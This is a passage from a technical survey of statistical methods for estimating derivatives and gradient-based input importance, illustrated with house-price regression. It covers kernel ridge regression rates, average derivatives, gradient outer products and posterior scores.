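The space $H$ has an inner product, written $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$, with the property that $f(x)=\langle f,K(x,\cdot)\rangle$ for every $f$ in $H$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the slope is an inner product too, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds it:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|\le\kappa_i\|f\|_H,\qquad \kappa_i^2=\sup_x\left.\frac{\partial^2K(x,x')}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_i}\right|_{x'=x}.$$

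For the Gaussian kernel above, $\kappa_i=1$. The fit to the two points has norm 1.04, so its slope cannot exceed 1.04 anywhere.

If $f$ belongs to $H$, we can apply the inequality to the error $\hat f-f$. When the norm of the error goes to zero, the slopes of $\hat f$ converge to those of $f$ at every point. The ripple $\sin(n^2x)/n$ from the first section has slopes of size $n$, so its norm under this kernel would have to be at least $n$. A small error norm therefore rules out such a ripple, much as a bound on curvature did.

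But small errors in the values do not guarantee a small error in norm, so convergence in norm needs its own proof. Liu and Li compare $\hat f$ with $f_\lambda$, the function the same penalised fit would return with unlimited data. The difference $\hat f-f_\lambda$ comes from the finite, noisy sample, and $f_\lambda-f$ is the bias from the penalty. Their more general bound (Theorem 4) covers any sufficiently differentiable kernel and any fixed number of inputs. With high probability, the largest error in a derivative is at most the largest error in the same derivative of $f_\lambda$, plus a constant times $1/(\sqrt n\,\lambda)$. The constant depends on the kernel, the noise and the size of $f$.

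A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the bias but increases the second term. If $f$ is very smooth relative to the kernel, meaning that $f(x)=E[K(x,X)g(X)]$ for some square-integrable $g$, the bias in the slopes is at most of order $\sqrt\lambda$. The two terms then balance at $\lambda=n^{-1/3}$, and the error is of order $n^{-1/6}$. This exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, but the result avoids the curse of dimensionality only by assuming more about $f$ as inputs are added. With ten inputs and a kernel from the common Matérn family, $f$ must have roughly twelve derivatives or more.

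Liu and Li's other bound (Theorem 2) is sharper. Any such kernel can be written as $\sum_i\mu_i\psi_i(x)\psi_i(x')$, where the eigenfunctions $\psi_i$ are uncorrelated patterns over the inputs and the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ decrease to zero. The theorem additionally assumes that one constant bounds all the eigenfunctions, and it replaces the factor $1/\lambda$ with a smaller quantity that depends on how many patterns the penalty leaves largely intact.

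### One penalty for derivatives of every order

The sharp rate (Theorem 14) covers a special case with one input, uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$. The eigenfunctions are the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis, and the eigenvalues shrink like $i^{-2a}$. The regression function has matching smoothness $a$, which means that its Fourier coefficients $f_i$ satisfy $\sum_i i^{2a}f_i^2<\infty$ or the stricter condition $\sum_i i^a|f_i|<\infty$. If $a>k+1/2$ and the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the root mean squared error of the $k$-th derivative is, with probability at least $1-n^{-10}$, at most of order

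$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{(a-k)/(2a+1)}\qquad\text{when }\lambda\text{ is of order}\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2a/(2a+1)}.$$

This matches Stone's minimax rate for one input, up to a logarithmic factor. The formula for $\lambda$ does not depend on the derivative order $k$, so a single fit gives rate-optimal estimates of values, slopes and second derivatives, as far as the smoothness condition allows.

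A rough calculation, ignoring logarithmic factors, shows why. The penalty multiplies the $i$-th wave in the data by $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones, with the transition around frequency $N=\lambda^{-1/(2a)}$. Losing the faster waves causes an error of about $N^{-a}$ in the values, and the noise in the $N$ remaining waves adds about $\sqrt{N/n}$. Taking $k$ derivatives multiplies the $i$-th wave by about $i^k$. Both errors are largest near frequency $N$, so both grow by a factor of about $N^k$, and the same choice, $N\approx n^{1/(2a+1)}$, still balances them. The error in the $k$-th derivative is then about $N^{-(a-k)}$.

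Liu and Li contrast this with local polynomials and smoothing splines, whose best smoothing parameter generally depends on the order of the derivative. The contrast depends on the smoothness of $f$. For the local planes of the first section, one radius was right for both the height and the tilt when $f$ had two derivatives. If $f$ has a third derivative, then with one input the best radius for the tilt is of the larger order $n^{-1/7}$, while the best radius for the height is still of order $n^{-1/5}$. Under kernel ridge regression, one smoothing parameter suits both the function and its derivatives over a much wider range of smoothness.

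If the kernel does not match $f$, and $f$ has smoothness $b$ instead of $a$, the same calculation suggests that the lost waves add an error of order $N^{-b}$ and that the best cutoff is $n^{1/(2b+1)}$. This requires $b$ to be below $2a$ and the kernel to have the derivatives needed. A kernel smoother than $f$ can therefore still reach the optimal rate, but only with a smaller penalty than the theorem's formula gives. With $a=4$ and $b=2$, $\lambda$ should be of order $n^{-8/5}$ rather than $n^{-8/9}$. In practice $b$ is unknown, but Liu and Li report that choosing $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood (the probability of the data under a matching Gaussian model) tends to adapt to $b$ when the kernel is smoother than $f$. They leave the proof to later work.

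Under the Fourier condition, a function with $a>3/2$ must also have the same value and slope at both ends of $[0,1]$, because the sines and cosines are periodic on that interval. This excludes a rising straight line, and also house prices that always rise with floor area. In effect, the theorem treats the interval as a circle, which removes the edges, where slopes are hardest to estimate.

### How the method did in simulations

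Liu and Li tested the estimator on functions that do not join up at the ends, so the simulations go beyond the theorem. They used

$$f_1(x)=e^{-4(1-2x)^2}(1-2x),\qquad f_2(x)=\sin 8x+\cos 8x+\log(4/3+x),$$

with 500 uniformly distributed inputs and 100 repetitions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, although the preprint, *On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in KRR Estimators* (Liu and Li, 2020), gives 0.1 for the first function. They ran kernel ridge regression with a Matérn kernel and with a Sobolev kernel of smoothness 2. The competitors were local quadratic fits, a penalised cubic smoothing spline and LowLSR, which smooths differences between neighbouring observations.

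| Derivative | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sobolev kernel best; Matérn kernel close to the spline | Matérn kernel best; Sobolev kernel close to the spline |
| Second | Matérn kernel best | Matérn kernel best |
| Third | Both kernels ahead; spline worst | Both kernels ahead; spline worst |

LowLSR gives no estimates near the edges, so Liu and Li scored it only at interior points. Its errors on first derivatives were still the largest and most variable. They did not include it in the comparison on third derivatives. The Sobolev kernel's good results on second and third derivatives do not confirm the theorem, because with $a=2$ the condition $a>k+1/2$ covers only the first derivative.

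In a separate experiment with $a=4$ and sample sizes from 10 to 500, the error in the slope fell roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, the rate the theorem predicts. The error of local quadratic fits was larger and fell more slowly. Liu and Li chose the bandwidth for those fits by cross-validation on predicted values, and acknowledge that a bandwidth suited to slopes might have done better. The comparison is still fair for the agent, who would have to tune the same way.

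### Confidence bands and bias

Because $\hat f$ is linear in the observed prices, so is its slope. Write $\partial_iK(x,X)$ for the row of kernel derivatives at $x$. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated slope, given the inputs, is

$$\sigma^2\,\partial_iK(x,X)\,(\mathbf K+n\lambda I)^{-2}\,\partial_iK(x,X)^T.$$

The standard deviation of the estimate measures only how much it would vary around its own average over repeated samples. The penalty moves that average away from the true slope, so the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is not a reliable 95% confidence interval for the true slope.

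In the two-point example, the estimated slope at 0.5 is $0.4412\,(Y_2-Y_1)/(n\lambda+0.3935)$. Suppose that the true function is $f(x)=x$, with slope 1, and that $\sigma=0.1$.

| $n\lambda$ | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Average 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.159 | 0.81 to 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.126 | 0.65 to 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.045 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

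A heavier penalty narrows the interval while moving it away from the truth. An analyst who judged the fits by their bands would prefer the last row. (Even with no penalty the average estimate is not 1, because the kernel still has to fill in the curve between the two points.)

Tuo and Zou, in *Asymptotic Theory for Linear Functionals of Kernel Ridge Regression*, work out when an analyst may ignore the bias. Their theory allows several inputs and does not need Fourier eigenfunctions. It assumes that $H$ is equivalent to a Sobolev space of order $m$, which holds for Matérn kernels and means roughly that the functions in it have $m$ square-integrable derivatives. The inputs fill a convex region with a density bounded above and away from zero, $f$ lies in $H$, and $m>d/2+k$. At an interior point, the standard deviation of the estimated $k$-th derivative and its worst-case bias over functions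 of norm at most 1 are then of order

$$n^{-1/2}\lambda^{-(d+2k)/(4m)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda^{1/2-(d+2k)/(4m)}.$$

The ratio of the worst-case bias to the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n\lambda}$, whatever the number of inputs, the smoothness or the order of the derivative. A single $\lambda$ of order $1/n$ therefore balances the two for derivatives of all orders, with several inputs as well as with one. The penalty that minimises the average prediction error is larger, of order $n^{-2m/(2m+d)}$. With that penalty, the ratio grows without bound as $n$ increases, but slowly. For one input, $m=2$ and 1,000 observations, it is about 2, ignoring constants.

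With $\lambda$ of order $1/n$, the worst-case error is of order $n^{-1/2+(d+2k)/(4m)}$, which is Stone's rate for smoothness $a=m-d/2$. The $d/2$ is subtracted because a Sobolev norm limits roughness only on average, so the worst function can concentrate all its roughness at the point of interest. For ten inputs and $m=7$, the slope exponent is 1/14, as in the first section's table. Tuo and Zou also show that, for a fixed $f$ in $H$, the bias at this $\lambda$ shrinks faster than the standard deviation, which justifies the simple interval in large samples.

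They checked this with 500 observations of two functions of one input, noise with a standard deviation of 2, and 800 repetitions. Coverage was close to 95 percent over most of the range but slightly lower near the left edge for one function. The intervals were narrower than those of a local polynomial and two spline methods that correct for bias, but they were still very wide. For the first function, the average width was 12.6, while the true slope ranges only from $-10$ to about 4.5. Wide intervals were expected because the noise was larger than the signal in this test, but they show that an interval can have valid coverage and still be too wide to tell us much about the slope.

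*Estimation and Hypothesis Testing of Derivatives in Smoothing Spline ANOVA Models* (Liu, Li and Li, 2023) develops both estimates and tests of derivatives for functions of several inputs. According to Tuo and Zou, the paper's argument relies on kernels that are products of one-input kernels and does not carry over directly to Matérn kernels.

### Fitting gradients directly and penalising them

Sayan Mukherjee and Ding-Xuan Zhou proposed fitting the gradient without first fitting $f$. For two similar houses, the difference in price should be close to the gradient times the difference in inputs. Their method looks for $d$ functions $g_1,\dots,g_d$ in $H$, collected in a vector $g$, that make

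$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\bigl(Y_i-Y_j-g(X_i)\cdot(X_i-X_j)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{l=1}^d\|g_l\|_H^2$$

small, where the weight $w_{ij}$ is large for nearby pairs. The penalty acts on the gradient itself, which suits an analyst who has no use for predictions. In exchange, the analyst has to choose the width of the weights as well as $\lambda$, and the calculation involves all pairs of data points and $d$ unknown functions. The fitted functions also need not be the gradient of any single function, whereas the plug-in estimate always is. He, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Nonparametric augmented probability weighting with sparsity*, cite high computational cost as an unsolved problem for a later pairwise method that adds a penalty for selecting inputs.

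Rosasco, Villa and colleagues (2012), in *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization*, keep $f$ as the unknown and penalise its derivatives in order to select inputs. They minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n(Y_j-f(X_j))^2+\tau\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\left(\frac{\partial f(X_j)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}+\nu\|f\|_H^2\right).$$

The square root groups all the slopes along one input, so the penalty tends to push them to zero everywhere at once. Without the square root, the penalty would shrink all slopes a little and remove no input. A sum of absolute slopes would set slopes to zero at scattered houses. *Structured nonlinear variable selection* (Gregorová, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet, 2018) extends the idea with derivative penalties modelled on the group lasso and the elastic net, two standard penalties for linear regression.

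The solution is again a finite sum, but it contains derivatives of the kernel as well as the kernel itself, so it has $n(d+1)$ coefficients instead of $n$. Rosasco and colleagues prove that the predictions are consistent for a suitable sequence of penalties. They prove only one direction of the selection result, so their theorem does not guarantee that the method finds exactly the relevant inputs. The penalty also shrinks the slopes of relevant inputs, so the fitted slopes are poor estimates of the true slopes' size.

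Rosasco and colleagues also give an example in which slopes cannot reveal that an input is relevant. Let $x$ be uniform on the two intervals $[-2,-1]$ and $[1,2]$, with output $-1$ on the left and $1$ on the right. The input completely determines the output, yet the slope of $f$ is zero wherever there are data. Similarly, if every house in the records had been either under 60 m² or over 200 m², and each group had its own fixed price, floor area would have a true sensitivity score of zero. Concluding that an input with a zero score is irrelevant therefore requires either a connected support or a class of functions in which any function that is constant on one interval is constant everywhere.

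He and colleagues select inputs more simply. They fit ordinary kernel ridge regression, compute the average squared slope for each input, keep the inputs above a threshold, and refit. *Efficient kernel-based variable selection with sparsistency* (2018) had already proved that thresholding these gradients finds the right set of inputs as $n$ grows. The guarantee requires every relevant input's average squared slope to exceed a minimum, which in He and colleagues' version shrinks at best like $n^{-1/6}$, the exponent from the general bound above. That factor is 0.32 at 1,000 observations and 0.1 at a million, so the theorem covers only inputs with strong effects.

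## Averages and outer products of gradients

The estate agent can score floor area with a single number even if her slope estimates at individual houses are inaccurate, as long as the errors cancel when she averages them. For the signed average, they largely do. With three inputs and a regression function with two bounded derivatives, halving the worst-case error of the slope at one house takes 128 times as much data. Halving the error of the average slope can take as little as four times as much if the density of the inputs is smooth enough.

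### Why averaging helps

Suppose one house sold for far more than similar houses usually do. That sale pulls the fitted curve up around its floor area, so the fitted slope becomes too steep for slightly smaller houses and too shallow for slightly larger ones. A slope estimate at a single floor area includes the whole error there. In the average over all houses, the two errors have opposite signs and cancel if there are as many slightly smaller houses as slightly larger ones. The remaining error depends on how fast the density of houses changes at that floor area, and it stays bounded however small the bandwidth is. Each sale therefore adds an error of order $1/n$ to the average, and $n$ independent errors of that size add up to about $1/\sqrt n$.

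Smoothing bias does not cancel in the same way, so estimating an average slope requires a smaller bandwidth than estimating the slope at one point. *How sensitive are average derivatives?* derives a formula for the best bandwidth of a kernel estimator and finds that this bandwidth undersmooths the density of the inputs. Manage and colleagues, who needed slopes at individual points, widened their bandwidths before estimating them.

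### The average slope from prices and a density

The leftover error suggests a way to compute the average slope without differentiating a regressor at all. Let $p$ be the density of the inputs and $\partial_i$ the partial derivative along input $i$. Then

$$E[f_i'(X)]=\int f_i'(x)\,p(x)\,dx=-\int f(x)\,\partial_ip(x)\,dx=-E[Y\,\partial_i\log p(X)].$$

The second step is integration by parts, which leaves a boundary term: the difference in $f(x)p(x)$ between the two ends of each line parallel to axis $i$. The formula holds only if this term is zero. The last step uses $\partial_ip=p\,\partial_i\log p$ and the fact that the mean of $Y$ given $X$ is $f(X)$.

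Without the boundary condition, the two sides can differ. If floor area is uniform between 50 and 150 m², the density is flat and the right-hand side is zero for every $f$, but the true average slope is $(f(150)-f(50))/100$. To estimate that slope, the agent needs the values of $f$ at two particular points, and averaging no longer helps her. A density that falls smoothly to zero at the edges avoids the problem.

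For standard normal inputs, $\partial_i\log p(x)=-x_i$, so the average slope is $E[YX_i]$. With $f(x)=x^3$, both equal 3. Bruna and Hsu describe the resulting estimator, the sample average of $Y_jX_j$, and show that it needs a sample size well above the number of inputs, but not one that grows exponentially with that number. This is a large improvement on the slope estimates in the first section's table, but it depends on knowing the density.

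When the density is unknown, Härdle and Stoker, in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, replace it in the formula with a kernel density estimate $\hat p$. Dividing by $\hat p$ is unstable where data are sparse, so they drop the points where $\hat p$ is very small. Under smoothness conditions, the resulting estimate of the average derivative is root-$n$ consistent (its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$) and approximately normal in large samples.

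Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, avoid the division by changing the estimand. They weight each slope by the density, and the same integration by parts gives

$$E[p(X)f_i'(X)]=-2E[Y\,\partial_ip(X)].$$

*Nonparametric regression* (2017) gives the estimator as $-\frac2n\sum_jY_j\,\partial_i\hat p(X_j)$. With a symmetric kernel, the estimator averages over all pairs of houses, multiplying each pair's difference in price by a weight that depends on its difference in inputs. Powell and colleagues prove that the estimator is root-$n$ consistent and asymptotically normal, and they provide consistent variance estimates, so the agent can compute an ordinary confidence interval.

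The $1/\sqrt n$ rate does not depend on the number of inputs $d$, but the smoothness it requires does, as a rough calculation shows. The estimated density slope at a point has a variance of about $1/(nh^{d+2})$, which must go to zero. Smoothing causes a bias of order $h^P$, so $\sqrt n\,h^P$ must also go to zero for the bias to be negligible next to the $1/\sqrt n$ error. Both are possible only if $P>(d+2)/2$. An ordinary kernel has $P=2$, which is enough for only one input. With ten inputs, $P$ must be at least 7, so the density needs about eight derivatives. Powell and colleagues reduce the bias with a higher-order kernel, which takes negative values in places so that the leading bias terms cancel. Their working paper, *Semiparametric Estimation of Weighted Average Derivatives*, uses a jackknife for the same purpose.

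Density weighting makes slopes at ordinary houses count more than slopes at unusual ones. Econometricians accepted this because they were mostly interested in single-index models, in which $f(x)=g(u\cdot x)$ for some weight vector $u$. The gradient is then $g'(u\cdot x)\,u$, so every weighted average of gradients is proportional to $u$ and gives the same relative weights for the inputs. The choice of weighting still affects precision. Newey and Stoker (1993) derived the smallest variance that an estimator of a weighted average slope can achieve, and found the form of the best weighting for inputs with an elliptically symmetric distribution.

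An analyst can also average the slopes of locally fitted planes directly. *A method of estimating the average derivative* proves that this average is asymptotically normal too, under conditions that differ from Härdle and Stoker's.

### What each average hides

As in the first section's example, the signed average is zero when $X$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $f(x)=x^2$. The average absolute slope is 1 and the average squared slope is $E[4X^2]=4/3$. These two averages register the input, but they lose other information:

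| Function on $[-1,1]$ | Signed average | Absolute average | Squared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Flat, except for a slope of 10 on a tenth of the range | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The absolute average is the same for all three functions, so it does not distinguish a steady rise from a U-shape or a sudden jump. The squared average is ten times as large for the jump as for the straight line, although both rise by the same total amount. Two analysts could therefore rank the same inputs differently without either being wrong, if one cares about typical slopes and the other about steep ones.

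### Why noise raises squared scores

Squaring also turns noise into upward bias. Suppose the estimated slope at a house is the true slope $s$ plus an error with mean zero and variance $v$. The expected square is then $s^2+v$. As with absolute slopes, averaging over more houses does not remove the excess.

In the second section's example, where noise alone produced the score, each estimated slope has a standard error of about €212 per square metre, so $v$ is 45,000 in squared units. On average, an irrelevant input scores 45,000 and an input with a true slope of €200 everywhere scores 85,000. The second score is less than twice the first, although the true scores are zero and 40,000. $v$ also differs between inputs because the data determine some slopes more precisely than others, so an irrelevant input with a large $v$ can outrank a relevant one with a small $v$.

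This makes it hard to test whether an input has no effect. A test that rejects "no effect" when the interval covering the middle 95 percent of the score's distribution excludes zero will reject every time. For example, suppose the estimated slope is exactly 0 with a standard error of 1, and we describe our uncertainty about the slope by a normal distribution. The middle 95 percent of the squared slope then runs from 0.001 to 5.0, which excludes zero even though the data agree with a slope of zero as closely as possible.

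The usual normal approximation also fails when the true slope $s$ is zero, which is the case a test of no effect has to handle. If the estimated slope has error $e$, its square is $s^2+2se+e^2$. When $s$ is large, the error in the square is mostly $2se$, which has the same bell shape as $e$. When $s=0$, only $e^2$ is left, which is never negative and is strongly skewed.

One remedy is to split the data in half, estimate the slope separately in each half and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the expected product is $s^2$ with no added $v$. The product can be negative, as an unbiased estimate must sometimes be when the true value is zero. However, each half gives a noisier slope than the full data would, and splitting does not remove smoothing bias, which both halves share.

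The agent therefore faces a trade-off. The signed average has confidence intervals that remain valid even when its true value is zero, but a value of zero does not mean that the input is irrelevant. If the support is connected, a squared score of zero does mean that the input is irrelevant, at least to average prices, but the standard intervals fail when the true score is zero.

### The expected gradient outer product

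Scoring inputs one at a time also misses how they act together. The expected gradient outer product,

$$G=E[\nabla f(X)\,\nabla f(X)^T],$$

is a $d\times d$ matrix with the squared scores on its diagonal. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $f_i'(X)f_j'(X)$. For any unit vector $v$, $v^TGv$ is the average squared slope of $f$ in the direction $v$, so the leading eigenvector is the direction of greatest average variation.

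Take $f(x)=(x_1+x_2)^2$ with independent standard normal inputs. Both partial derivatives equal $2(x_1+x_2)$, and $E[4(X_1+X_2)^2]=8$, so

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}8&8\\8&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 16, for the direction $(1,1)$, and 0, for the direction $(1,-1)$, so the output does not change if $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls by the same amount. We cannot infer this from the squared scores, 8 and 8, because they would be the same for $\sqrt2(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which depends on both inputs separately. That function's matrix has zeros off the diagonal and two eigenvalues of 8. The signed averages are zero for both functions.

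The multi-index model extends the single-index model by letting $f$ depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues note in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct* that, under mild conditions, the eigenvectors of $G$ with non-zero eigenvalues span exactly the relevant directions. Even when every direction matters somewhat, $G$ shows which matter most.

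The ranking of directions depends on units. If we record $x_2$ in units half as large, its slopes halve, the leading eigenvalue falls from 16 to 10, and the leading eigenvector turns towards $x_1$. Only the zero eigenvalue stays the same, because a change in the inputs that leaves $f$ constant does so in any units.

### Estimating the matrix

Trivedi and colleagues estimated the matrix in 2014 from the finite differences of the second section. They collect the $d$ differences at each data point into a vector, multiply the vector by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices into an estimate $\hat G$. Their assumptions are essentially those behind the finite-difference scores. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, for large enough $n$,

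$$\|\hat G-G\|\le\frac{6R^2}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{\ln d}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)+F\cdot D,$$

where

$$D=\frac{\sqrt d}{t}\sqrt{\frac{A_n}{nh^d}+2h^2R^2}+R\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(d/\delta)}{2n}}+\|\mu_t\|\right)+\|\varepsilon_t\|$$

and

$$F=3R+\|\varepsilon_t\|+\frac{\sqrt d}{t}(hR+C_n).$$

Here $R$ is the maximum length of the gradient and $C_n$ is a cut-off that the noise rarely exceeds. The vectors $\mu_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ contain the boundary masses and the changes in slope within a step, and $A_n$ again includes the noise variance and slowly growing factors. $D$ bounds the average error in the estimated gradients. $F$ appears because the difference between two outer products, $aa^T-bb^T$, has norm at most $\|a-b\|\,\|a+b\|$, and $F$ bounds the second factor.

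Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the estimate is consistent if $t\to0$, $h\to0$, $h/t^2\to0$ and $(n/\log n)h^dt^4\to\infty$. The printed bound does not quite deliver this. $F$ grows like $1/t$, while $\|\mu_t\|$ and $\|\varepsilon_t\|$ typically shrink only in proportion to $t$, so their product with $F$ does not go to zero. (The bound for several classes in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* has the same form.)

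The conclusion still holds after a small change to the proof. If $e$ is the error in an estimated gradient, the error in its outer product is at most $2R\|e\|+\|e\|^2$. The original proof already bounds the averages of both $\|e\|$ and $\|e\|^2$. With thin-tailed noise, and up to logarithms, both averages go to zero when $h/t\to0$ and $nh^dt^2\to\infty$, the same conditions that sufficed for the scores. For Lipschitz slopes and a boundary mass of order $t$, the exponent is also the same as for the scores, $1/(2(d+2))$, so by this argument the whole matrix is no harder to estimate than its diagonal.

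Noise inflates the matrix just as it inflates squared scores. If the errors along different inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, they add $v$ to every eigenvalue and don't change the eigenvectors. In the example, the eigenvalues become $16+v$ and $v$. The noise then affects the directions less than the scores, but no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold below which to treat eigenvalues as zero. If some slopes are noisier than others, the eigenvectors tilt towards the noisy inputs.

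Trivedi and colleagues used the matrix to define a distance for prediction, $\sqrt{(x-z)^T\hat G(x-z)}$, which rotates the input space as well as stretching it. In a simulation with 50 inputs, they applied a random rotation to the inputs after generating the outputs. Prediction with the matrix worked about as well as before, while weighting each input by a single score helped much less. This is to be expected, because after a rotation almost every input has some effect on the output.

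On real data the gain over separate scores was less regular. These are errors of kernel regression with a box kernel, relative to always guessing the average:

| Dataset | Unweighted | One score per input | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.038 |
| Wine quality | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.687 |
| SARCOS, joint 1 | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Barrett, joint 1 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.093 |

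Trivedi and colleagues write that the matrix versions dominate. That is fair for classification, where the matrix beat separate scores on six of seven problems with the same kind of neighbourhood, but in regression it won on only six of eleven. A matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries to estimate instead of $d$, and on some problems the extra flexibility probably does more harm than good. On the larger Barrett sample, finite differences took 377 seconds, compared with 1,651 for local planes, and had competitive accuracy.

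### A kernel version

Kernel ridge regression offers exact derivatives to put into the matrix. Fukumizu and Leng (2018), in *Gradient-based kernel dimension reduction for supervised learning*, average

$$\hat M(x)=\nabla k(x)^T(\mathbf K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbf K_Y\,(\mathbf K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla k(x)$$

over the data points, where $\nabla k(x)$ holds the derivatives of the $n$ kernel functions at $x$ and $\mathbf K_Y$ holds the kernel values between outputs. If we replaced $\mathbf K_Y$ by $YY^T$, this would be the outer product of the plug-in gradient from the third section. With a richer kernel on the outputs, the method looks at the gradients of many functions of $Y$ at once. Suppose that age had no effect on the average price of a house but made prices more variable. The matrix $G$ would contain nothing about age, whereas the kernel version could detect it. Fukumizu and Leng leave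 open whether their method always finds every relevant direction.

Their consistency theorem gives an error of order

$$n^{-\min\{1/3,\,(2\beta+1)/(4\beta+4)\}},$$

so the exponent lies between 1/4 and 1/3 whatever the number of inputs. The parameter $\beta\ge0$ measures how smooth the derivative of the kernel is. Even for $\beta=0$, it must be possible to write that derivative at $x$ as $E[k(\cdot,X)h(X)]$ for some function $h$ in the kernel's space. A polynomial kernel can satisfy this, because its space has finite dimension. The Gaussian kernel cannot, because $h$ would have to be concentrated entirely at the point $x$, and no ordinary function is. The theorem therefore does not cover the Gaussian kernel that Fukumizu and Leng use in all their experiments.

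Their appendix suggests another way to show that the slopes converge. For a fixed function of $Y$, it proves that the estimate converges in the norm of the kernel's space if the conditional mean is smooth enough, and convergence in that norm implies that the slopes converge too. In an experiment on recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, a variant of the method reduced the data to 25 directions, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using them misclassified only 3.9 percent of the letters.

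### Smoothed gradients and a faster rate

If the analyst wants only the relevant directions, the slopes themselves need not be accurate. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, replace the gradient at a point $\theta$ by its average over a normal distribution centred there with standard deviation $h$. Integration by parts turns this average into

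$$\beta_h(\theta)=\frac1{h^2}E[f(Z)(Z-\theta)],\qquad Z\sim N(\theta,h^2I).$$

The data do not follow this normal distribution, so Yuan and colleagues reweight each observation by the ratio of the normal density to $p(x)$. They draw $m$ centres from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, give each centre its own share of the data, and split each share in half. Multiplying the estimates from the two halves removes the noise bias, as it did for squared scores.

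The method is fast because the bandwidth $h$ does not have to shrink. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated subspace is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, for any number of relevant directions. A fixed bandwidth would not give an accurate estimate of $G$, but every smoothed gradient still lies in the relevant subspace, and Yuan and colleagues prove that smoothed gradients at many centres together span it. For example, a single average over all the data would miss the direction of $z^2$, but averages over windows centred to the left and right of zero detect it.

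For $(x_1+x_2)^2$, every entry of the smoothed matrix is $8\sigma_\theta^2$. The theorem requires $\sigma_\theta<h/\sqrt{20}$, so with $h=1$ each entry is below 0.4, compared with 8 in $G$. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors. The fast rate therefore applies to the directions, and the eigenvalues of the smoothed matrix do not estimate average squared slopes.

The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows $p$ and that $p$ is positive everywhere, with tails heavy enough to keep the reweighting stable. The noise must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and $f(X)$ needs a finite sixth moment. When $p$ is unknown, Yuan and colleagues suggest estimating the density ratio from additional inputs without outputs, which works best when such data are plentiful. The constant can also be large. For standard normal inputs and a polynomial of degree $r$, it grows like $d^r$, so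 the sample size must grow like $d^{2r}$. Going from 10 to 20 inputs with a cubic function would require 64 times as much data.

### A posterior distribution for squared scores

None of these matrix estimators comes with an error bar for each input. *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* (Deng, Coker and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to compute one for many kinds of model. It treats the regressor as a weighted sum of features, $f(x)=\sum_k\beta_k\phi_k(x)$. The features can come from a random forest with softened splits, the last hidden layer of a neural network, random sine waves that approximate a kernel, or the curves of an additive model. With a normal prior on the weights and normal noise, the posterior of the weights is also normal. The analyst draws many sets of weights from this posterior and computes each input's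 average squared slope for each draw.

The posterior mean of the score is the score of the average fit plus a term that grows with uncertainty about the weights. This term adds to the bias from noise. With a weak prior, the squared fitted slope of an irrelevant input already has an expected value of about $v$, and the posterior spread adds roughly another $v$.

Deng and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the posterior for the score concentrates around the true score at least as fast as the posterior for $f$ concentrates around the true function. The theorem assumes that differentiation is bounded on the model class, meaning that the average squared slope of any function in the class is at most a constant $C$ times its average squared value. This rules out the ripple $\sin(n^2x)/n$, whose slopes are about $n^2$ times as large as its values. For a fixed, finite set of smooth features,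 some $C$ normally exists. But a class that can approximate every smooth function contains ever faster ripples, so no single $C$ works for the whole class. If the feature set grows with the sample, so does $C$, and the scores converge only if the errors in the values shrink fast enough to offset that growth.

By the second theorem, $\sqrt n$ times the error in the score approaches a normal distribution, so posterior intervals have the right coverage in large samples. The theorem also requires the dimension of the space of derivatives to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The variance of the limiting distribution is proportional to a quantity that is zero when the true slope is zero everywhere. For an irrelevant input, the limiting distribution is therefore a single point, so the theorem does not provide a test of whether an input has an effect.

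Deng and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on only five of 25 to 200 inputs. They drew the inputs from two artificial distributions and three real datasets (census records, heart disease and heart attacks), and ran each of 320 scenarios 20 times. They measured how often a relevant input outranked an irrelevant one. The forest version generally did best for small samples and many inputs, but the additive model did better on larger samples with many categorical inputs. Models that predicted better mostly ranked inputs better too, with exceptions such as the additive model on 500 census records.

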